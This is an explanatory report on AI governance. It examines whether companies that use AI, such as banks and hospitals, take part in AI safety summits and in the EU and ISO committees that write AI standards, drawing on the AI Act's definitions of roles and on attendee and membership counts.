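# The absence of companies that use AI from AI safety and governance forums, and its effect on standards

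## Deployers, developers and the bodies that write AI safety rules

Research conferences, government summits and technical standards committees produce rules and norms for safe artificial intelligence (AI). A common complaint is that the companies that buy and use AI stay away from them. After a 2025 conference in Paris, Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* noted that academics, governments and AI vendors had attended while enterprises were "conspicuously absent". How much this matters depends on what those companies know that the participants don't, and on how much force the resulting rules have. Most of the terms needed to discuss both questions come from the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use.

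### Roles under the AI Act

The Act's definitions depend on what an organisation does with an AI system, whatever its industry. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private, non-professional use. Banks, hospitals and tax offices that use AI are therefore deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Some providers supply a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A downstream provider is a company that builds its own AI system on a model, often one made by someone else.

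The Act does not define "developer". The word is used here in its everyday sense, to mean an organisation that builds AI models or systems. Most developers are also providers, but a company that writes no code is a provider too if it commissions a system and sells it under its own name.

One company can hold several of these roles. A large software company, for example, is a deployer if it screens its own job applicants with AI. But complaints about absent deployers are about deploying companies, meaning those that use AI in their own work but whose main business is not AI or information technology.

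### A bank buys a loan-screening system

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores consumer loan applications. A software firm built the system on another company's general-purpose model. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with hiring and school admissions, so the strictest duties short of a ban will apply to the system from 2 December 2027.

The model developer knows what went into the model and how the model did on its tests. It controls when a new version replaces the old one. It answers for the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, and under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online edition of the text, a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Often, though, the model developer will have no idea that anyone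 is scoring loans with its model. Software firms commonly reach models through a cloud service, and in that arrangement, as Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out, the software firm may have a contract with the cloud company and none with the model developer. (Daniel Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, or CERRE, a think tank; Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the work.)

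Most of the legal burden falls on the software firm, which is both a downstream provider and the provider of a high-risk system. It knows which loan data it used for tuning and testing, decides which settings the bank can change, and writes the instructions for use. Before the sale it must put the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. After the sale it must keep any logs it controls and correct faults. These duties are in Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, including documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping.

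As deployer, the bank has fewer duties. It must follow the software firm's instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that it must have competent people oversee the system, take care over data quality, monitor the system in operation, and warn others and suspend use when a risk appears. The bank must also tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, as another law firm, Taylor Wessing, notes. Not every deployer recognises these duties as its own. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes "That is the vendor's job" as the usual misconception.

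### What the bank can see

The bank decides the cut-off score, which applicants go through the system, and how many minutes a loan officer gets per file. It also sees the results. For example, the system might treat seasonal income as unstable and mark down farm workers, of whom the software firm's test data held very few. Loan officers could begin to override those scores, and the bank could receive complaints. A year later, its files could show that the farm workers approved despite their scores had repaid as well as everyone else. The bank would also have the evidence if the opposite happened, and busy officers stopped reading applications and accepted every score, without exercising the oversight that the software firm had designed.

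Some failures arise from how products interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a hospital that runs four AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because the risk scores it receives don't mean quite what they did when its vendor validated it. Each vendor could truthfully report that its product works. The example is stylised and doesn't record a real accident, but a bank that feeds a fraud score into its loan system, and the loan score into a pricing tool, has built the same kind of chain.

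The spread of AI agents, which act with some autonomy across changing tasks, probably makes deployers' knowledge more valuable. CERRE (2025) argued that agents shift much of the relevant risk to deployment choices, which deployers control.

The software firm can also see some of what goes wrong when the bank uses the loan system. If the system runs on the firm's servers, the firm sees every score and can spot patterns across forty client banks that no single bank could. As a provider, it must also collect and review experience from the system's use. But it doesn't have the repayment record, the complaints or the reasons for overrides unless the bank passes them on. Nobody, including the bank, learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

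### When the bank becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

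It is still unclear how this works in practice. Schnurr discusses a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants, then uses it on existing staff, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. That is likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes of the kind a bank would make every quarter are harder to classify, such as lowering the cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplied, or retraining on the last twelve months of applications. So is a vendor's own upgrade to a newer underlying model. Much depends on which changes the first conformity assessment anticipated. The provider decides how broad that assessment is, and Schnurr observes that this gives it a strategic choice about who bears the burden of re-assessment later. A bank therefore has an interest in any standard that addresses these questions.

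A bank that licenses a general-purpose chat assistant and builds a tool on it to rank loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical changes to the assistant. It is unclear whether the same applies if loan officers only ask the assistant to summarise application files. A low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers.

Once the role passes to the bank, the first provider must cooperate and give the bank technical documentation, access for testing, and an account of known limitations and failure modes. The first provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause is very likely to become standard in licences for general-purpose systems.

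Suppose the bank instead builds the loan-screening system itself, on the same general-purpose model. It replaces the software firm in the chain and becomes provider, downstream provider and deployer at once. It counts as a provider even without a sale, because "putting into service" in Article 3 includes supply for an organisation's own use. The bank must then carry out the conformity assessment and run the quality management system, and it holds both the test results and the repayment records. This closes the knowledge gap between provider and deployer, provided the bank's data scientists talk to its branches, but not the gap between the bank and the model developer. Heavy fine-tuning (further training of the model on the bank's own data) could also make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third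 of the original model's training computation, which few banks would approach with a large model.

Attendance counts are hard to interpret because some companies that use AI also build it. A bank's expert on a standards committee may be there because the bank builds AI systems, and may argue as a software company's expert would.

### From conferences to harmonised standards

Research conferences such as the one in Paris have no legal force and only influence what specialists regard as the problem. At government summits, states sign declarations that are not legally binding. Voluntary commitments are more specific, since each company publicly promises to do a particular thing, but a company that breaks its promise usually faces only embarrassment.

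A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The EU has one for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission presents it as a compliance tool comparable to a harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The code does not carry the same legal benefit as a harmonised standard.

International standards come from ISO and IEC, whose joint committee SC 42 handles AI. Companies adopt these standards by choice or because a customer insists. Ranking them above a code of practice is debatable, because an ISO standard has no effect in EU law by itself, though it can gain one if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission accepts it. The Commission considered this route for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management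 requirement. It told a European Ombudsman inquiry that it had found the standard unsuitable, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

Harmonised standards have the most force. The Commission requests them, and for AI the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have given the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if it complies, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only after this citation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover" them, which is known as the presumption of conformity. The standard remains voluntary, and the software firm could demonstrate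 compliance some other way, but it would have to persuade the authorities from scratch. If it followed the standard, the authorities would have to show what was wrong. Most firms will presumably follow the standard because that is easier, so its wording matters a great deal even though it is optional.

JTC 21's work is late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The first standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records as applicable from 14 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. The software firm can therefore use it, and so can the bank that builds its own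 system. A firm that follows it is presumed to comply only with the quality management requirements, because the standards on matters such as data and accuracy are still in preparation.

The bank that buys the system gains no presumption of conformity. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which deal with the system and its provider, and leaves out the deployer's duties in Article 26. The resulting standards will still affect the bank's daily work, because the covered articles include those on logs, on the information a deployer receives and on human oversight, which the bank's own staff will carry out.

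### Three separate claims

Critics of the absence of deployers, the companies that use AI, usually claim together that deployers are absent, that their absence changes the rules, and that the changed rules are worse. But deployers could be absent without this affecting the rules, and their absence could change the rules without making them worse.

It is hard to measure how far companies that use AI are absent from standards committees. Responding to a charge that industry dominates JTC 21, the European Commission defended a central role for industry, arguing that private organisations are the main users of harmonised standards. "Industry" here includes both software firms and banks. The Commission also conceded that the committee's online platform does not show experts' employers, only the national standards body that appointed them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more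 openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Showing that deployers' absence changes the rules requires a passage or an agenda item that would have been different if they had been present. A text that addresses only providers is not enough evidence. EN 18286 is about providers because Article 17 puts the duty of quality management on them, and a committee made up of deployers would have had to start from the same article. Deployers' interests may also be represented in their absence, since a software firm that wants to keep its customers has some reason to argue for them.

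The changed rules may be worse for some groups and better for others. Forrester argues that companies buying AI have the most leverage to demand that it be safe, which assumes that they would use a seat on a standards body to ask for more safety. A bank might well ask for fuller disclosure of failure modes from its suppliers, but it might equally ask for lighter monitoring duties for itself. A standard with lighter duties would benefit the bank at the expense of loan applicants.

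## Which companies attend AI safety summits and conferences

Guest lists are the best way to test whether deployers are absent. The British government published lists of the organisations at the first two international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The evidence for later meetings is less complete, and may be a press office's list of names, a set of signatures, or just a total.

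### A counting rule

Each entry on the organisers' lists counts as one company, so Google and Google DeepMind are two companies at Bletchley and one in Seoul. Trade associations, non-profits, public research institutes and investors don't count as companies. Whether a company counts as a deploying company depends on the definition of information technology, which here covers software, online platforms, cloud computing, chips, consumer electronics and AI. Telecoms operators and companies with large businesses both inside and outside information technology are borderline cases. They get a separate count because putting them in either group would change the result.

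### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 industry entries, five of which are not companies. techUK is a trade association for the British technology industry. The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded a few months earlier. The Omidyar Group brings together the investments and philanthropy of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. EleutherAI and Apollo Research were non-profit research groups.

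Associations can represent companies that don't attend, and techUK and the Forum were both at the meeting. All four of the Forum's founders were also listed separately, so it added no new interest. techUK has many more members, but most of them sell technology.

That leaves 35 companies. Thirteen are AI labs or model platforms, such as OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. Eight are large internet, cloud and computing groups, and nine sell software, data, security or AI services, including Palantir, Databricks and Darktrace. Arm, Graphcore and Nvidia design chips, and Samsung Electronics and Sony make electronics. No hospital group, carmaker, airline or drug company had an entry, and no bank had one under its own name.

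Sony is the closest to an exception. It makes cameras, image sensors and games consoles, but also films and music, and in 2023 it owned a bank and a life insurer. The list doesn't show which part of Sony the delegate came from. Alibaba is also borderline because its largest business is online retail, but it publishes its own family of language models and is unlikely to have attended as a retailer. Samsung Electronics runs large factories and sells washing machines, but its main products are phones and memory chips, so it belongs with information technology.

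Salesforce is a difficult case for another reason. It sells customer relations software, and its clients include the kinds of banks, retailers and manufacturers that are missing from the list. Palantir and Faculty, a British firm that builds AI systems for clients, are in a similar position. All three presumably hear a lot about what goes wrong in use and could pass it on, but as suppliers they have reasons to keep quiet about their own products' failures.

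Bletchley therefore had no clear deploying company among its 35, and two borderline ones.

The Seoul summit was smaller, and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 industry entries. Two are not companies: the Frontier Model Forum again, and the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is an Abu Dhabi government research centre that the Bletchley list had put under academia and civil society. Of the 16 companies, seven are AI developers, seven are large technology groups, and the other two are Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom.

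Seoul, like Bletchley, had no company that was clearly a deployer of AI rather than a developer. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, has many uses for AI in serving its millions of customers and running its network, but it is a borderline case because it also builds language models and sells AI services. Amazon is also borderline. Its entry at Bletchley was for Amazon Web Services, its cloud arm, but its entry in Seoul was for the whole company, which earns most of its revenue from retail. LG's entry was for LG AI Research, the group's laboratory, rather than the companies that make its appliances and batteries.

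The lists also don't show whether a company attended or whom it sent. The British government last updated the Bletchley list on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, so it covers organisations that had confirmed, some of which may not have attended. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), by a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that companies sent legal representatives to Seoul instead of chief executives. If a bank had been on the list, it might also have sent a lawyer, who would probably know little about how loan officers treat a score.

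More importantly, both summits were by invitation, so the zeros reflect whom the hosts asked. They can't be used to judge whether any bank wanted to come. Bletchley was about the most capable models, so the companies that build them were the obvious guests. Public-sector users of AI were arguably present, since 27 governments besides the British one were on the list, and governments run tax offices, benefits systems and, in many countries, hospitals. But their delegates probably came as regulators and diplomats, so it would be a stretch to count them as users of AI.

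### The G7 and the Paris Call

In June 2026 the French government invited AI executives to the G7 leaders' summit at Évian. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), this was only the second time G7 leaders had met the private sector in a formal summit session. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* lists eleven executives expected at the summit, and notes that there might be more. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Sarvam AI, Synthesia, Meta, Salesforce and Sakana AI. The names were provided by the French president's office, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American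 dominance*, adds the head of Domyn, an Italian AI company. The theme of the executives' working lunch with the leaders was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", but all twelve companies build AI or other software, and none of them mainly uses AI that others have built.

Large users of AI had another route to the G7 through the Business 7, in which employers' organisations from the member countries draft joint recommendations for the leaders. Medef, the French employers' federation, had been consulting its members since January. It announced that the heads of Renault, BNP Paribas and the nuclear fuel company Orano would be at its summit in Paris on 10 and 11 June, the week before the Évian summit. A carmaker and a bank could therefore put their views on AI to the G7, but only as part of a long set of recommendations on many subjects, whereas developers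 got a session with the leaders about AI alone.

Behram (2026), in *The Company They Keep*, sees the Évian guest list as a sign that the G7 is organising itself around power it doesn't formally hold. That would explain the choice of companies, since governments had just learned how much a new model could do to their cybersecurity, and a bank has no control over what such a model can do.

On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration about the most advanced models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten company signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Eight of the ten had been on the guest list for Évian. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*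 (2026), dated a day later, leaves out Sakana AI and lists nine governments instead of six. Neither version includes a deploying company, though the declaration is open to new endorsements.

Signatures are an imperfect guide to attendance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions although the United States didn't sign. A company that deploys AI could also have taken part without signing, but this seems unlikely because there were only about 50 participants, whom Macron described as heads of state and government, leaders of the largest AI labs, researchers and experts.

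### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

It is much harder to establish that companies that use AI were absent from the largest meetings. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 for Bletchley, over 1,000 for the Paris summit of February 2025 and 600,000 for the New Delhi summit of February 2026. These figures are rough, since the official Bletchley list has 120 governments and organisations.

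The Paris summit seems to have no public attendee list comparable to the British ones. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, described a gathering of global leaders, technology executives and scientists. That fits the famous guests, but several hundred other people also attended, and some of them may well have worked for French banks or manufacturers.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation, and it included an exhibition. It recorded 600,000 participants, almost certainly including many from Indian banks, hospitals and factories, so it is very probably false that companies that use AI were absent. They may have had little influence, though, because visiting an exhibition is very different from appearing on the main stage. The heads of major technology companies attended on the fourth day. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained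 that civil society organisations had no part in the main discussions. It is unclear how large businesses from other industries fared, because the attendance total isn't broken down by employer.

Critics of the New Delhi summit complained of "corporate capture", while Forrester complained that enterprises were missing. Both complaints can be true, because the corporations that Alanoca and Okolo criticise are the few that control AI models and platforms, and a summit can be full of these companies but include hardly any of their customers.

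Companies that deploy AI might also attend side events. Alanoca and Okolo name several that have emerged around the official summits, including AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. They describe these events as spaces for the AI ethics and safety communities, especially for people the main agenda had sidelined. That description fits researchers and campaigners better than insurers, though it doesn't rule insurers out.

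The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states took part alongside the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Over 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. But the "private sector" includes both companies that use AI, such as hospital chains, and companies that develop it, and there is no way to tell how many of each attended without a list of companies.

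The AI for Good Global Summit followed in Geneva the same week. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, holds it every year. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half the speakers at the 2025 summit came from technology companies. UN agencies, governments, universities and all other businesses made up the rest.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The best evidence against the claim that companies that use AI are absent from these forums is the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the 2026 AI for Good summit. The commission includes heads of state, UN officials and business leaders, and its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. ITEdgeNews, an African technology news site, published the names of all 44 founding members.

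Twenty-five of them come from companies, once the politicians, officials, non-profits, investors and one trade association are set aside. Seven of these are deploying companies:

- FedEx, the delivery company
- the drug companies Pfizer and Roche
- ArcelorMittal, a steelmaker
- Bel, which makes cheese
- Adecco, a staffing company
- LSEG, the owner of the London Stock Exchange

LSEG is the least clear case of the seven because it sells a lot of financial data and software. Another seven companies are borderline. Bharti, MTN, Orange and Vodafone are telecoms groups, Grab runs a ride-hailing and delivery app, Reliance is in oil, retail and telecoms, and Amazon is again both a retailer and a cloud company. The other eleven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and the consultancy Accenture, are AI or information technology businesses.

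Deploying companies thus make up over a quarter of the Commission's companies, and more than half if the borderline cases count. This looks deliberate, since the launch announcement described the members as leaders who build technology, deploy it at scale, shape policy and represent communities. FedEx's member, Vishal Talwar, also has a job close to the technology, as the company's chief digital and information officer with responsibility for its digital transformation, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Vishal Talwar*. Most of the other business members are chief executives or chairs. Membership doesn't guarantee attendance, since a busy chief executive may send a deputy or nobody.

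How much this counts against the claim depends on what the Commission works on. Its stated purpose is to find practical ways to strengthen trust in AI and support responsible innovation. Much of its work is on access to infrastructure and skills, and on using AI to address global problems. Tanner and colleagues report that the Commission, at its first meeting, made the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Safety is part of its work, but a smaller part than at Bletchley or in the Paris Call.

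The Commission's membership therefore shows that large users of AI will join an international AI body when invited. It is weaker evidence that they attend discussions of model safety. Anthropic and Cohere are on all five of the lists that name companies (Bletchley, Seoul, Évian, the Commission and the Paris Call), while the seven companies that are clearly deployers appear only on the Commission's. Five lists are too few to establish a rule, particularly as France was the host for two of them.

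### Research meetings

Forrester made its remark about the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in Paris in February 2025. The remark rests on what an observer noticed rather than on a count. Forrester sells research and advice to business managers, so it was well placed to notice their absence, but it also had an interest in telling them they should have attended. The speakers it named were academics, such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from AI companies, including Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. Forrester conceded that most enterprises "aren't immediately concerned with AI's existential questions", but thought the sessions on bias and on explaining models' decisions were relevant to their business.

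The second conference, in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* described it as taking place in a room that most business leaders had never heard of. The description is rhetorical, but it agrees with what Forrester saw a year earlier. Some of the researchers may have been company staff, since large banks also employ AI researchers.

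Technical workshops draw an even narrower range of attendees. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, held one in Seoul on 6 July 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference. Nearly 200 people came from "frontier labs, academia, government, and AI safety organizations", according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The speakers included staff of OpenAI, Alibaba, Hugging Face and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models.

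It would be unreasonable to blame anyone for the absence of companies that use AI from the workshop, because most of the talks covered topics such as how to detect deception inside a model, to which a hospital has little to contribute. The opening panel was a partial exception, because it discussed why systems that excel on benchmarks still fail in ordinary use, and deployers see such failures first-hand. Still, absence from a research workshop matters less than absence from a summit or a standards committee, because rules aren't written at a research workshop.

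### Counts by meeting

The company column leaves out associations, non-profits, public institutes and investors. A dash means that the available evidence doesn't support a count.

| Meeting or body | Evidence | Companies | Deploying companies | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Official list, 40 industry entries | 35 | 0 | 2 (Alibaba, Sony) |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Official list, 18 industry entries | 16 | 0 | 2 (Amazon, SK Telecom) |
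| Safe and Ethical AI conference, February 2025 | Remark by Forrester | – | Absent, by that account | – |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Press description and a total | – | – | – |
| Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026 | Total of more than 800 | – | – | – |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Total of 600,000 | – | Almost certainly some | – |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | Names in press reports, possibly incomplete | 12 | 0 | 0 |
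| Seoul Alignment Workshop, July 2026 | Organiser's description, nearly 200 people | – | – | – |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Description of groups present | – | – | – |
| AI for Good Global Commission, July 2026 | 44 founding members | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signatories on the Canadian list | 10 | 0 | 0 |

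## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list for JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards, whereas governments published guest lists for the first AI summits. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the two organizations' code of conduct commits experts to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. The available counts of the committee's members are therefore indirect, and the two main ones differ.

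A company joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that the company pays the national body a membership fee and can then ask to join the national delegation. JTC 21's five working groups draft the standards, and the experts in them speak for themselves and their employers. The national bodies vote on the drafts, and each settles its country's position in a national mirror committee, a group of its own members that follows the European work. An organisation can therefore influence a standard both by helping to draft it and by helping to decide how its country votes.

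### A count from LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled 143 names by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then adding people whom other members' posts described as taking part and a few more from speaker profiles and similar pages. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 presumably include officials and the staff of standards bodies.

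The sample covers a large part of the committee. During the investigation, the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300, from over 20 countries. But the sample isn't random. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others. That is hard to accept, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious motive to mention JTC 21 on a profile, while a civil servant or a hospital physicist has much less of one. Several people involved in the committee thought the list looked accurate, which is some reassurance about the names on it but not about who is missing.

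Consultants are hard to classify in any count because they don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee. Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. A consultant could equally be working for an insurer. Grouping consultancies with companies makes sense for counting members with commercial interests, but it doesn't help identify deployers.

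### The committee's own questionnaire

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. On 14 March 2025 the group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The questionnaire closed on 31 March (ETUC, 2025). The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the results. Thirteen months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

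The numbers behind the newer claim don't seem to be public. In June 2025, ETUC promised in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to publish the final results in a later issue. In September it reported that JTC 21 had published them internally in August and promised a synthesis in the next issue, but the November issue had none. In December ETUC wrote that the task group had presented its findings at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, and listed the topics without figures. There is no public response rate either, so "more than half of the experts" could mean more than half of those who replied, which would be a much weaker result if only a third of the experts did.

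Both counts could still be right, most likely because the Commission's count included some consultants as "independents". In the LinkedIn sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the groups that the Commission lists would have had 72 members, a majority. If all 24 had, the groups would have had 62% of the members. These figures treat the 29 unclassified people as outside industry, but even if 17 of them belong to industry, counting all the consultants as independents would still give the Commission's groups a majority.

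Other differences could push in the same direction. ETUC's December newsletter counts Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, as part of civil society, and the questionnaire may have too. Experts from consumer groups and unions had more reason to answer a survey about inclusiveness than standards managers at chip companies did. The committee was also growing, and the Commission had repeatedly urged public authorities to join. It is impossible to tell how much each difference mattered without the survey answers.

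### Deployers among the named companies

Neither count separates companies that use AI from companies that build it, but the employers that Corporate Europe Observatory names allow a partial split. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two, and Google, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm had at least one each. AI and information technology companies therefore employed at least 18 of the 54 company representatives, about a third. Philips and DEKRA had two each.

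The rule applied to the summit lists is misleading for a standards committee. It would count Philips and DEKRA as deploying companies because neither is mainly in information technology. Philips makes medical scanners and patient monitors, some with AI built in, so for those products it is a provider, and the hospitals that buy them are the deployers. It surely uses AI in its own offices and factories too, but that is unlikely to be why it sends two experts to JTC 21. DEKRA inspects vehicles and tests and certifies products. It may one day earn fees for checking AI systems against the standards, so its interest is very different from that of a bank that bought a loan-screening system.

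That leaves up to 32 company representatives without a named employer. More than half of all company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. The investigation mentions telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity among their industries. Medical device makers are in much the same position as Philips, cybersecurity firms are information technology companies, and telecoms operators are borderline. The investigation names no bank, insurer, retailer or hospital group as a member.

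This is weaker evidence than the absence of banks from the Bletchley Park list, because Corporate Europe Observatory was looking for large technology companies and had little reason to mention a bank if it found one. But its interviewees said that lobbying by industries other than big technology was negligible, so any experts that banks have on JTC 21 probably aren't lobbying very hard for the banks' interests.

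Deployers may also sit on the committee under other labels. A tax office or public hospital that sends an expert counts as a public authority, and therefore as non-industry in the Commission's figure. Small Business Standards, which represents firms that mostly buy AI, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. However, its experts may themselves run AI start-ups, in which case they would poorly represent firms that only buy AI. In 2025 JTC 21 also gave liaison status to AIRISE, a group of 14 organisations that promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, especially by small firms. AIRISE is probably the closest to an association of industrial deployers among the bodies publicly linked to the committee, although its members also include research and technology organisations.

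### The French, British and Dutch mirror committees

A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of three:

| Mirror committee | Listed members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About a fifth | 2 people |
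| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | – | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

A dash means that Corporate Europe Observatory gives no figure. The United Kingdom appears because its standards body still takes part in European standards work after Brexit. These counts are better evidence than the LinkedIn search because they start from published lists. Their industry shares are close to the 55% in the JTC 21 sample, which makes that sample somewhat more credible. The national counts don't show consultants separately, so it is less clear what "industry" includes.

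The largest technology companies sit on committees in more than one country. Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft are on both the French and the British committees, and Google and Meta are also on the British one. A company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, and then discovering that they all had the same line manager. A bank with branches across Europe could also join several national bodies, but a regional hospital could not, because it operates in only one country.

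Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the position its national committee agreed on, which limits their power. But people in these posts usually have time to follow everything, and their opinions influence the committee while it is still deciding. One JTC 21 expert also noted that there are ways to abstain that lead everyone else to object.

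The time members spend on the work may matter more than membership itself. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, the count of 89 British members doesn't show much about who influences a draft, and a company that uses AI would gain little from joining in name only. It would need to pay someone to read hundreds of comments and attend meetings every week or two.

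### SC 42, the international committee

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, affects European standards directly. By May 2025 CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, and ETUC reported that most of them were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts.

Most public information about SC 42 concerns who runs it. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings, the chair was a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of the working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Convenors are influential because they decide when a group has reached consensus. Editors, who maintain the text of a draft, were also mostly from companies. JTC 21's public project overview named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one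 from IBM.

None of these leaders worked for a company that mainly uses AI. But leaders aren't a fair sample of members, because running a group takes a lot of time that ISO and IEC don't pay for, and companies with dedicated standards departments can spare it most easily. People active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 consists almost entirely of big technology companies. The only participation figures it could offer came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, which predates SC 42. In that study, industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

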